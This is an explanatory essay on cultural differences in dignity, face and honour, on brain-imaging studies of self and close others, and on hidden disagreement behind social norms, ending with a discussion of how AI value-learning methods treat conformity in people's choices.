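
| | Dignity: society | Dignity: self | Face: society | Face: self | Honour: society | Honour: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
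| Spain and Italy | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.53 |
| Greece and Greek Cypriots | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.48 | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Japan and South Korea | −0.59 | −0.79 | 0.38 | −0.22 | −0.46 | 0.09 |

Students' views of their societies mostly fit the theory. Dignity seemed most normal to the British and Americans, face to the East Asians, and honour to the students in Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt. But Spaniards and Italians saw honour as no more normal than the British and Americans did, although psychologists have often used Spain as an example of an honour culture. A second survey, of 5,471 adults in 14 societies, gave much the same results for honour.

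The Japanese and Korean students thought that people around them believed in face, but they did not personally believe in it more than students in most other regions did. The strongest personal support for face came from Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt. The Japanese and Korean results are what one would expect if many East Asians go along with face values mainly because they think others hold them. The results could also come from students comparing themselves with their compatriots.

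Vignoles and colleagues also asked students how bad they would feel about themselves if they did various things. Japanese and Korean students scored highest of all on feeling bad about damaging their family's reputation, at 0.85, compared with −0.67 for British and American students. But the societies showed no measurable difference on failures such as not being humble about one's achievements. So East Asian students' feelings about themselves do seem to depend on how others see their families, even if they aren't especially attached to the ideals of a face culture.

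Living among people who care about honour may also affect how people remember their own lives. In societies where students thought honour was more normal, they more often recalled events as an onlooker would have seen them. Within each society, however, students who thought honour was more normal did not do so more often than their compatriots. If the pattern is real, it seems to come from a shared way of life rather than from individual opinions about honour. The evidence for it comes from only 22 groups, with the men and women of each society counted separately.

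### Wanting esteem and wanting the act

Ana studies medicine because she wants to do what her family hopes for. Another student, Cara, only wants her family to admire her. Both would say that pleasing their parents matters to them. But if their parents mistakenly believed they were studying medicine when they were studying music, Cara would have everything she wanted, as long as nobody found out. Ana would have her parents' pride without having done what they hoped for, and would probably feel uneasy every time they mentioned it.

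Cara isn't necessarily under pressure. She may want esteem as much as other people want money, and a person who takes a dull job for the salary is usually acting on a preference. But medicine is only her means of getting esteem, so she could be equally happy winning a music prize that her parents boasted about. Anyone who concluded from her choice that she valued obedience, or medicine itself, would be wrong.

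Experiments on honesty can help separate the two motives, because people can cheat without anyone knowing. In the thesis *Self-Awareness and Ethical Behavior in Face and Dignity Cultures*, Chinese participants cheated less when they were made more aware of how they appeared to others, but not when they were made more aware of their private selves. Making Americans more aware of how they appeared to others did not reduce their cheating. Lee, Leung and Kim (2014), in *Unpacking East-West differences in the extent of self-enhancement*, likewise treat greater concern with the public than the private as one of four properties of face cultures.

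In these results, the Chinese participants look like Cara, who wants to seem honest. But thinking about how others see you can also remind you of a standard you hold yourself. In *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment*, Ho, Fu and Ng define face as both the self a person presents and the self others perceive. Someone who has absorbed others' judgements as deeply as the Hong Kong participants did may have no separate private standard but still care about being honest.

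It also matters whether meeting an expectation raises a person's standing or only prevents it from falling. Vignoles and colleagues note that people in face cultures easily lose face by failing to meet expectations. If everyone in a family becomes a doctor, a daughter who does so too may earn no particular admiration, while one who refuses may lose a lot. The daughter would then be in Ben's position, even if what she stands to lose is her self-respect. The first doctor in a family of shopkeepers might gain a lot of esteem, and might well be glad that her parents had asked.

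## Does the brain represent close others as part of the self?

Markus and Kitayama described the interdependent self as connected to others, perhaps figuratively. Some neuroscientists have taken the idea more literally and looked for brain activity that occurs both when people think about themselves and when they think about someone close to them. If a student's mother is part of how the student represents herself, it may be hard to separate the mother's wish for a doctor in the family from the student's own wishes.

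Brain measures could also avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. A son who thinks he should enjoy helping his father may say that he does, but he can't easily control how his brain responds in the first tenth of a second after a mistake. In *Culture Embrained*, Kitayama and Salvador (2017) argue that brain measures are reliably related to people's self-construal and to how far they have adapted to a new culture, unlike more traditional measures. But researchers usually measure self-construal with questionnaires. If people describe themselves inaccurately, as Kitayama himself believes, a brain measure's agreement with their descriptions is only weak evidence that the measure is valid.

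### Judging oneself and one's mother

In the usual experiment, a person lies in a scanner and sees a series of words such as "honest". They press one button if the word describes them and another if it doesn't. In other rounds, they judge whether the words describe their mother or a celebrity. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in brain cell activity. Researchers then compare brain activity between the different kinds of judgement.

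Much of this research concerns the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead on the brain's midline. *Self-referential processing in our brain* (2006), a meta-analysis, found that midline regions were active during self-related tasks in every study it covered.

Zhu, Zhang, Fan and Han (2007) gave this task to 13 Chinese and 13 Western participants, with a public figure in place of the celebrity. They compared activity in the medial prefrontal cortex in three ways:

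| Comparison | Chinese | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Self and public figure | More for self | More for self |
| Mother and public figure | More for mother | No reliable difference |
| Self and mother | No reliable difference | More for self |

They concluded that Chinese people use this region to represent both themselves and their mothers, while Westerners use it only for themselves. But 13 people are too few to show that two responses are equal. If the Chinese participants' responses to themselves and their mothers differed by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss the difference more than half the time.

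*Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* (2014) describes a similar result from other researchers, who tested people in Hong Kong familiar with both Chinese and Western culture. Brain activity for self and mother overlapped after participants saw Chinese cultural symbols but not after they saw Western ones. This experiment avoids comparing Chinese and Western participants, who differ in language, education and much else. However, if a few pictures can change the overlap, it probably reflects how people are thinking about their mothers at that moment rather than something permanent about who they are.

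But *Medial prefrontal cortex differentiates self from mother in Chinese* (Chen, Wagner and colleagues, 2013) found that the medial prefrontal cortex did respond differently to self and mother in people who had emigrated by choice. Perhaps people with a more independent self are more likely to emigrate, or emigrating makes people more independent.

Ma, Bang and colleagues, in *Sociocultural patterning of neural activity during self-reflection*, found a different contrast between Chinese and Danish adults. When participants judged themselves, the Danes had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while the Chinese had more in the temporoparietal junction, an area further back that is often active when people consider what others think. Differences in self-reported interdependence statistically accounted for the temporoparietal result. That result fits the idea that people in East Asia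 see themselves partly as others see them, but a student can care a lot about how her mother sees her without experiencing her mother as part of herself.

### Same region, different pattern

A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue. Suppose four blocks respond at levels of 4, 1, 3 and 2 when a woman thinks about herself, and at 2, 3, 1 and 4 when she thinks about her mother. Every block responds differently, but the average is 2.5 both times, so a researcher who compared only the averages would find no difference.

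In *Neural representations of the multidimensional self in the cortical midline structures*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2018) therefore compared patterns of brain activity instead of average activity. They scanned 69 students in Beijing, who judged themselves, their mothers and a celebrity on personality, physical appearance and social roles. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the patterns for judgments about the self differed from those for judgments about the mother and the celebrity. This counts against reading the earlier overlap as evidence that the Chinese brain represents self and mother as the same thing. But the study had no Western participants, so it can't show whether Chinese people distinguish themselves from their mothers less sharply than Westerners do.

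Activity in the region also seems to be a poor guide to how much somebody matters. According to *The Motivational Hierarchy between the Personal Self and Close Others*, earlier scans had found less activity there when people made judgements about their fathers than about their mothers or themselves. Yet when Chinese students gambled for different people, their brains responded about as strongly to wins for their fathers as to wins for their mothers or themselves. Studies of reward are therefore more relevant to whether people want to do what they do for their families.

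### Paying to help the family

In *Gaining while giving*, Telzer, Masten and colleagues (2010) scanned 14 Latino and 11 white young people in Los Angeles while they accepted or rejected 128 offers. Some offers gave the participant money at no cost to anyone. Others gave money to the family at the participant's expense, such as $5 for the family and $2 less for the participant. The researchers then picked one of two rounds at random and paid the participant and the family in cash.

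The two groups behaved almost identically. Overall, participants accepted about 66% of the costly gifts to their families, and earned an average of $77.51 for themselves and $48.29 for their families. Telzer and colleagues compared activity during these gifts with activity when participants gained money for themselves, looking at three regions that other researchers had linked to reward:

| Region | White participants | Latino participants |
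|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum | More for own gain | No reliable difference |
| Dorsal striatum | More for own gain | More for giving |
| Ventral tegmental area | More for own gain | Slightly more for giving, but not reliably |

The difference between the groups was reliable in all three regions. Evidence like this could help distinguish Ana from Ben, who make the same choice but differ in whether it leaves them better off. Telzer and colleagues reasoned that if people helped only out of obligation, their brains' reward regions should not respond.

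Two years earlier, the same participants had kept a diary every night for two weeks. Some had felt happier, and more like a good son, daughter or sibling, on days when they helped at home. These participants later showed more reward activity for giving relative to gaining, as did those who had said their family was important to who they were. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.67 and did not reliably differ between the two groups. The diaries are a useful check because they recorded feelings about real chores, such as cooking or looking after siblings. But with only 25 people, a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true one anywhere from almost zero to about 0.70.

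A high score for giving is also ambiguous because it is relative. A participant could get one by responding strongly to giving or weakly to money for themselves. Telzer and colleagues also suggest that Latino participants may have felt closer to their families and so experienced the family's money as partly their own, which would make giving less of a sacrifice.

Earlier experiments that Telzer and colleagues cite make the link between striatal activity and willing generosity less certain. In one, the striatum was active when money went to charity, whether people gave it voluntarily or had no choice. So it may respond to a good outcome even when the person didn't choose it. In another, activity in the ventral striatum during charitable giving increased when other people were present. That would be consistent with the motives of both Cara, who wants her family's admiration, and Ana, who wants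 to do what her family hopes for. Participants in the family study could also look forward to the reactions of the relatives who would receive the cash.

In *Neural regions associated with self control and mentalizing*, Telzer and colleagues reported that giving to the family also involved brain regions associated with self-control and with thinking about other people's minds. Even if participants needed self-control to overcome a wish to keep the money, they may still have preferred to give it overall. Ana, for example, prefers medicine overall but needs self-control to keep studying it when she would find music more fun.

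### Playing for a friend

Two studies suggest that interdependence brings a friend's interests closer to one's own. In *Error-Related Brain Activity Reveals Self-Centric Motivation*, Kitayama and Park (2014) had European Americans and Asians do a flanker task, in which people respond to a symbol while ignoring others beside it. Participants earned points either for themselves or for a same-sex friend. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the error-related negativity, a brief change in voltage just after a mistake.

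The European Americans had a stronger response to mistakes when playing for themselves. They also slowed down after mistakes, as people do when taking more care, but only when their own points were at stake. The Asians showed neither difference, and their higher interdependence scores statistically accounted for the error-response result.

The obvious interpretation is that the Asian participants cared about their friends' points as much as their own. The responses could also be equal because they cared less about their own points. Anxious people also tend to respond more strongly to errors, and some participants may have dreaded telling a friend about a bad score. Ben, who would feel guilty about letting people down, might respond the same way as Ana.

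Varnum and colleagues (2014) prompted participants to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent, instead of comparing ethnic groups. Those prompted toward independence had more activity in the ventral striatum when they won money for themselves than when they won it for a friend, while those prompted toward interdependence had about equal activity for both. As with the Hong Kong experiment, prompting participants makes it easier to attribute the effect to interdependence, but a response that changes with a prompt is harder to see as a fixed feature of anyone's self.

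In China, however, people's brains don't always respond to a friend's gains as they do to their own. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Motivational Hierarchy in the Chinese Brain*, had Chinese participants gamble for themselves, for a close friend or for their class. Winning for themselves produced a larger electrical response than winning for the friend or the class. In the experiment that included fathers and mothers, friends also ranked below the students and their parents, but above strangers. The two groups of studies used different tasks and measured different brain responses, so they may not conflict. But they suggest that many Chinese people respond to their parents' gains in a way that they don't respond to a friend's, which would fit Markus and Kitayama's view that interdependence is selective.

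Closeness also makes a difference outside such cultural comparisons. In *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function* (2025), 45 people shared their winnings in a guessing game. Their ventral striatum responded more when they shared with a close friend than with a stranger, but not for losses.

*Mothers exhibit higher neural activity in gaining rewards for their children* (2023) notes that people usually respond more strongly to rewards for themselves than to rewards for others, but reports the opposite when mothers played for their children. If the mothers were treating their children as part of themselves, we would expect an equal response, not a larger one, so it is more likely that they just cared a great deal about their children. The same could be true of a student who is delighted when her parents get what they want.

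### The supervisor's face

Strong responses to another person don't always come from affection. People usually identify which way a face is pointing slightly faster when the face is their own. *Who's Afraid of the Boss* (Liew, Ma and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 European American graduate students with 20 Chinese graduate students who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. Each student saw photos of themselves mixed with photos of either their own supervisor or another professor. The study measured reaction times and did not use a brain scanner.

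The Americans responded faster to their own faces than to either their supervisor's or another professor's. The Chinese also responded faster to their own faces when the other face was another professor's, but they responded faster to their supervisor's face than to their own when the two appeared together. The difference between the countries was reliable only when Liew and colleagues analyzed left-hand responses separately, which earlier research had given them some reason to do.

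Chinese students' fear that their supervisors would think badly of them averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.56 among the Americans. The more a Chinese student feared the supervisor's opinion, the faster they responded to the supervisor's face relative to their own. The students seem to have been on their guard, much as Ben might be if his father walked into the room, so their faster responses are poor evidence that the supervisor had become part of the self.

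The supervisors' status may also have mattered. Chinese students rated their supervisors' influence at 8.3 out of 10, while Americans rated theirs at 5.9. Americans with more influential supervisors had a smaller advantage for their own faces. Status can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese students rated the other professor nearly as highly and still responded faster to themselves. But students in any culture have good reason to pay attention to a supervisor who can decide their future.

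### From brain activity to a state of mind

Reverse inference means inferring what someone feels from which part of their brain is active. It is less reliable the more often the same region is active for other reasons. The striatum, for example, is also involved in movement and in learning from unexpected results. Suppose a region is active in 80% of situations people enjoy and 40% of those they don't. If you thought there was a 50% chance that a student enjoyed giving money to her family, seeing activity there should raise your estimate only to about 67%.

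Telzer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on this kind of inference and that their sample was small. With 14 people in one group and 11 in the other, a study can reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it is larger than one standard deviation. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only large observed differences reach statistical significance.

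Comparisons between countries are also harder to interpret when a different laboratory tests each group. In the study of supervisors' faces, the Chinese and American students differed in where they did the task as well as in culture. In brain-scan studies, differences between scanners can be mistaken for differences between cultures. Testing everyone in one laboratory helps, but one group may then be an ethnic minority or recent immigrants, as were many of the children in the experiments on choice.

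Pooling studies makes the basic findings more secure, but not always the cultural ones. In *Neural correlates linked to developmental and affective disorder-related self-referential processing*, a meta-analysis, Sawada, Edgar and colleagues (2026) confirmed that midline regions are active when people think about themselves. The results also depended on whom or what researchers used as a comparison, and on whether the material was positive or negative. Comparing the self with a mother may therefore give quite different results from comparing it with a celebrity, even for the same person. The meta-analysis was about age and mood disorders, so it doesn't settle whether Chinese people and Westerners differ.

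The brain data are most useful alongside other evidence. Brain activity in Telzer's participants matched diaries they had written two years earlier, which makes it more plausible that some people really do find helping their families rewarding, as Miller's Indian participants said they did.

Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would not measure preference, because Ben might enjoy his parents' thanks and still prefer a life in music to one in medicine. A brain scan also couldn't establish the constitutive view, on which some people's values can't be specified apart from their relationships. A student may use the same brain region to think about herself and her mother and still know that they want different things.

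Most of these experiments also did not test responses to others' expectations. Nobody had asked Telzer's participants to give up money, so their brain activity might show that they cared about their families, but not that they wanted to meet their families' expectations. Researchers could test for a relational preference by scanning people as they give the same gift to a parent who had hoped for it and to one who had not. Related research is scarce. *Personalized neural responses to self and filial reward* (2025) reported no known earlier imaging studies of people putting gifts to their parents before rewards for themselves.

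## How much conformity hides disagreement?

People can be wrong about what others expect of them. A student might give up music for medical school to please parents who would have been just as happy with a musician. Nobody would notice the mistake if the student never mentioned music and the parents took the medical school application as a sign of enthusiasm. If enough people make mistakes like this, a community can follow a norm that most of its members privately reject.

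### How an unpopular norm survives

The economist Timur Kuran wrote about hidden disagreement in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. Preference falsification means conveying a public preference that differs from the private one.

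Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, note that Kuran had in mind a lie that people lose something by telling, and that they tell to fit in with what they think most others want. Praising a friend's dull cooking out of kindness isn't falsifying a preference in this sense.

Preference falsification can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Each person knows that their own compliance is insincere but assumes that everyone else's is sincere. People can also falsify their preferences without misjudging what others think. Citizens of a dictatorship may clap at a parade even when they know that their neighbours hate the government too.

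Duffy and Lafky use the example of colleagues in a bar who all order beer, though each would secretly prefer a piña colada. Suppose there are 12 of them. In one version of the model, a drink is worth 9 to someone who prefers it and 3 to someone who doesn't, multiplied by the share of the group ordering it. Someone who prefers piña coladas then faces these values:

| Others ordering piña coladas | Value of ordering beer | Value of ordering a piña colada |
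|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 9.00 |

Nobody gains by switching to piña coladas until three others have done so. All 12 people can therefore keep drinking beer for a value of 3 each, even though they would get 9 each if they switched together. Once three have switched, everyone else who prefers piña coladas will follow. Once nine have switched, even someone who prefers beer does better by joining them (2.50 against 2.25), so conformity then hides the preference for beer.

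If the colleagues knew what the others liked, they could agree to switch. Pluralistic ignorance prevents this because each thinks the others don't want to. Some may even tease a colleague who looks at the cocktail menu. *I Want to but I Won't* (Miyajima and Yamaguchi, 2017) cites research in which people enforced norms they privately disapproved of. This enforcement makes the norm look even more popular.

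Duffy and Lafky tested their model by paying people according to rules like these and gradually changing which option earned each person more. Groups usually abandoned the old option after most members had stopped preferring it, but some kept it when the payment for conforming was large enough. The participants had no jobs or friendships at stake, so the experiment may understate how long people keep up a norm in ordinary life.

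People also differ in how many others they need to see dissent before they speak up. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls a list of these numbers a threshold sequence. Suppose five people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first speaks up, which is enough for the second, and soon all five have spoken. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would ever speak. The two groups could have identical private opinions, and an outsider couldn't tell which was about to change. Kuran (1989) pointed out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the campaign against him.

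### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

In early 2018, only 4% of young married Saudi men in a national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands commonly had the final say on this. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) investigated whether husbands were acting on a mistaken belief that most of their neighbours disapproved of women working outside the home.

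Researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, a man knew 15 of the others in his session. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Their average guess was that 63% of the others would agree. The men had a reason to guess accurately, because the closest guess in each session won a $20 gift card.

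The researchers then showed half of the men, chosen at random, how many in their session had actually agreed. Every man could either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
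| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

All these differences are reliable except the one in employment. The later figures come from the husbands' own reports and cover about three-quarters of the original men.

The men might have overstated their support for women working to sound modern. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this in a national survey of about 1,500 men by giving half of them a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some get a list with an extra statement, in this case about women working. If the average count is 2.0 without that statement and 2.8 with it, about 80% of people agree with it, though nobody can tell which people. Estimated support was 80% with this method and 82% when the researchers asked directly,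 so few men seem to have been lying.

On these figures, correcting the mistake immediately changed the behavior of about 9 men in 100, far fewer than the 87% who agreed with the statement. Two-thirds of the men who learned the truth still took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job outside the home, and many already worked from home. A man can also believe that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University that largely replicated the original result but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

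Some of the men who changed their minds about signing up may not have been hiding a preference either. A husband with no strong view who just wants to do what his neighbours approve of would also respond to learning their views. Indians in Savani and Wadhwa's experiment changed how they chose when they learned what most people approved of. But most of the Saudi men had said they supported women working before they saw anyone else's answers, which makes hidden disagreement the more likely explanation for many of them.

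None of this shows what the wives wanted, but a second experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues came closer. It involved about 300 women who had expressed interest in doing telephone surveys from home. A survey company offered them a choice between that job and one interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20% more. It told a random subset of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the mall job and 26% turned up to do it, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. Some may have worried less about what people would think, while others may have found it easier to persuade their husbands.

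Similar mistakes are common elsewhere. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in 60 countries. In both more and less gender-equal countries, people tended to underestimate how many others supported women's right to work outside the home. But in the more equal countries, they overestimated support for giving women priority in hiring for leadership positions, especially women's support. So people can also go along with a progressive norm because they think it is more popular than it is.

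### Japanese fathers who stayed at work

In the mid-2010s, fewer than 3% of eligible Japanese men took paternity leave, though over 60% of men in their twenties, thirties and forties said in a poll that they would like to. Miyajima and Yamaguchi surveyed 299 married men whose employers offered leave. On a six-point scale, the men's own attitude to leave averaged 4.22, but they guessed that other men their age would average 3.16. They also rated how much they would want to take leave if they had another child, and how likely they would be to take it, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

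| Own attitude | Guess about other men | Would want to | Would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 4.97 | 4.11 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 4.67 | 3.13 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 2.79 | 2.24 |

Men who viewed leave favourably wanted it about equally whatever they thought other men's views were, but those who expected disapproval were less likely to take it. A second survey of 425 men showed the same pattern after adjusting for the tendency to give respectable answers.

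Expected disapproval explains only part of the gap between wanting leave and taking it. Men who thought that others approved still scored 0.86 lower on taking leave than on wanting it, perhaps because of money or workload. The gap was 1.54 among men who expected disapproval, which leaves less than half of that gap to be explained by their beliefs about other men. Some of the men who expected disapproval may also have had good reason to worry. They were guessing the views of men in their twenties to forties, and an older boss might really have disapproved.

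Since then, paternity leave has become much more common. In spring 2022, the government began requiring firms to ask employees whether they intended to take leave. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 30% of eligible men had taken leave as of October 2023, up 13 percentage points in a year. By August 2026 the figure was 50.9%, according to News On Japan's *Japan Male Parental Leave Rate Tops 50% for First Time*.

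This is what we would expect if many men had wanted leave but hadn't wanted to be the one to bring it up. But the government was also promoting leave to businesses, and men's attitudes may have changed. Now that about half of new fathers take leave, a father who would rather be at work might feel unable to say so, like the beer lover in a bar full of piña coladas.

### Drinking at Princeton

American students also hide their doubts from one another. Prentice and Miller (1993) found that students at Princeton University rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes another survey, in which almost two-thirds of students endorsed a moderate statement about drinking and fewer than 20% endorsed either of two more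 permissive ones. Yet over 60% thought one of the permissive statements represented the general attitude on campus. The same kind of mistake helped protect a much more harmful norm in 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

Schroeder and Prentice studied 452 new Princeton students who joined one of two kinds of discussion in their first week of classes. In one, they learned that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, and talked about why. In the other, they talked about making responsible decisions for themselves. Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, and those from the second reported 5.05.

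This result is only just statistically reliable, and the researchers had followed up only 143 students when they had to stop because of an article about the project in the student newspaper. Students in both groups came to see their peers as slightly less comfortable with drinking, by about the same amount, so Schroeder and Prentice concluded that hearing about the mistake had weakened the pressure to drink rather than changed students' estimates of what was normal.

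The Society Pages suggests that students may under-report their own drinking, in which case their view of their peers may be more accurate than it looks. Students might also claim to be less comfortable with drunkenness than they are because it sounds responsible.

Hidden disagreement can also turn into real agreement. Over a semester, the men in Prentice and Miller's research shifted their attitudes towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought, though the women did not. A researcher who met these men only at the end of the semester would have found that they sincerely accepted the norm, without knowing that a misunderstanding had helped to persuade them.

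### Pretending to be independent

Where people admire independence, they may hide how much they care about pleasing others. Suppose an American student goes to a nearby college mainly because her parents want her close to home, and is happy to do so. She may tell her friends that she fell in love with the campus, because doing what her parents want sounds childish. Her friends, some of whom did the same thing, conclude that everyone else decided alone.

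A person who hides a relational preference is also falsifying her preferences. Mary, the girl in San Francisco who was embarrassed to hear that the experimenter had consulted her mother, might have minded less if nobody else had been there. Studies that compare openly obedient Asians with openly independent Americans could therefore overstate both how much the Asians want to obey and how much the Americans want to be independent.

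### Obeying a rule one thinks unfair

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think does little for those who already know that others share their objections but would face consequences too serious to act on them. In *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, Wainryb and Turiel (1994) asked people from Druze and Jewish communities in Israel to judge conflicts between family members. The Druze are a religious minority in which husbands and fathers traditionally have authority over the family. Druze women recognised that men had this authority, but often judged it unfair.

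A wife in such a family may obey her husband because he controls the money or could divorce her, rather than because she misjudges what other wives think. If she and her neighbours complained to each other every day, there would be no pluralistic ignorance among them, but they would still have to obey.

A Druze wife may love her family, take her duties to them seriously and want to stay, and still think that her husband shouldn't decide whom she can visit. Her complaint shouldn't be treated as a sign that she has an independent self. Turiel argues in *The Culture of Morality* that people often mistake discontent with unfair arrangements for a lack of commitment to the community. Averaging everyone's answers to describe a culture can easily hide her view, particularly if those in charge have more chances to speak for everyone.

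### Telling willing conformity from reluctant conformity

Five kinds of evidence can help show whether someone has a relational preference or is complying under pressure. The table gives the simplest prediction for a woman who regularly does what her family expects.

| Evidence | Relational preference | Compliance under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose in private | Still does it | Stops |
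| She can report her view anonymously | Is glad to do it | Would rather not |
| She learns that her family doesn't mind | Stops, a little disappointed | Stops, relieved |
| She can easily leave | Stays | Leaves |
| She looks back years later | Is glad she did it | Wishes she had refused |

Private choice removes the fear of being seen, but it can also remove the point of the act. A woman may skip saying grace when she eats alone and still love saying it with her family, and she might be upset if they gave it up. Her behaviour in private shows only that she doesn't much value saying grace by herself. An observer who took it as evidence of her true values would wrongly conclude that she says grace with her family only because of pressure.

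Anonymous reports let people disagree without being punished for it. But the question has to be about what people want for themselves because, as the Saudi figures show, they can support a general right without wanting to use it. People can also complain anonymously without consequence, so their complaints may not reflect what they want. A man might say in a survey that he dreads Sunday lunch with his in-laws, then miss it badly when they move away. Agreement can mislead too. Living Economics points out that someone who has never heard anyone argue that women should get the same education as men may not think of it. That person would agree with the norm even in a secret ballot.

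Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others expect shows whether those beliefs were affecting what they did. It doesn't show whether they had wanted to meet the expectation, since Ana and Ben would both go back to music if their families stopped minding. The Saudi experiment is more informative because the men had given their own opinions first. Learning what others think can also create a new expectation. A man who reads that 87% of his neighbours support women working may worry about looking old-fashioned.

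When people can escape an expectation without giving up anything else, **exit** helps show whether they agree with it. The households near Chicago that could tick a box to avoid a fund-raiser were in roughly this position. People who leave a family or religious community give up much more than the expectation. A woman who dislikes her community's dress code may stay because her sisters are there, so her staying shows only that she prefers the whole arrangement to her alternatives. If she leaves, it may be because of a cruel uncle rather than the dress code.

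**Regret** has the advantage that the person knows how things turned out, but that knowledge also makes it unreliable. A doctor worn out by night shifts may wish she had never gone to medical school, even though at 18 she wholeheartedly wanted to do what her parents hoped. Another may have applied only out of fear and now be glad she did. Neither knows what a different career would have been like.

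It is therefore better to combine several kinds of evidence. If a man says anonymously that he dislikes a norm, follows it in public and drops it as soon as he learns that his neighbours dislike it too, a relational preference is unlikely to explain his conformity. The woman who says grace only in company is harder to classify from her behaviour, but a researcher could ask her privately whether she would like her whole family to stop.

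## Is the split between private values and conformity a cultural assumption?

The tests for telling willing from reluctant conformity assume that a woman who does what her family expects also has her own view about doing it. Some philosophers and AI researchers suspect that this assumption reflects one culture's view of people as separate individuals. If they are right, it matters for value learning, in which engineers infer people's values from their choices, ratings or instructions so that an AI system can act on those values.

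*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers usually infer what people value from their choices. They assume that people mostly choose what they value most, but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone picks option *c* is proportional to exp(βU(*c*)), where U(*c*) is how much they value the option and β is how reliably they pick the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost stop making mistakes. The engineers observe the choices and work backwards to U.

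Ana is glad to do what her family hopes for, while Ben only wants to avoid the consequences of defying his. With the expectation in place, each values medicine 1 unit more than music. If β is 1, each has a 73% chance of choosing medicine, so the method leads to the same conclusion about both. If the engineers leave the expectation out of their model, they will still predict 73% after the families stop minding which one they choose, when the true figure would be 12%.

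The complaint that value learning is culturally biased goes roughly like this:

1. Some methods treat what people do because of norms as noise around their true values.
2. For some people, meeting expectations is part of what they value, or their values can't be stated apart from their roles.
3. So those methods impose one culture's idea of a person on everybody else.

This could support the weak conclusion that AI systems shouldn't discount norm-following by default, or the strong conclusion that some people have no private preference for a system to find.

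### Do value learners discount conformity?

The most common methods for learning people's values from their choices don't separate private values from conformity. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They point out that observed choices mix values with social pressure, addiction and passing fads, so someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether ambition or pressure drives them. If a student chooses medicine because he fears his parents, a standard value learner infers that he likes medicine.

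Ratings of AI answers are even further from private taste. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the people companies pay to rate answers usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they would personally want. If engineers excluded everything people did to meet a standard, few ratings would remain.

The premise fits some recommender systems better. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, wanted to separate users' "real interest" from their conformity. In their example, a sports lover buys a bicycle for its tyres and speed, while an office worker buys the same one only because it sells well. Their method gives each user and each product one set of numbers for interest and another for conformity. It combines the user's and product's interest numbers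 into one score and their conformity numbers into another, then adds the two scores to predict whether the user will click.

A click doesn't show why the user made it, so the researchers looked for clicks that probably had a single cause. If a user clicks on an obscure bicycle and ignores a popular one, popularity can't explain the click, so interest probably does. If the user clicks on the popular one, either interest or popularity could explain it. The clearest evidence of what people really like therefore comes from their unpopular choices. That works well for someone who enjoys being different, but someone who sincerely likes what most people like will leave much less evidence of it.

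Even so, Zheng and colleagues add conformity back in to make the recommendation. They use "conformity" to mean following what is popular among strangers, which is very different from obeying one's mother. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023) uses the same two causes, interest and conformity.

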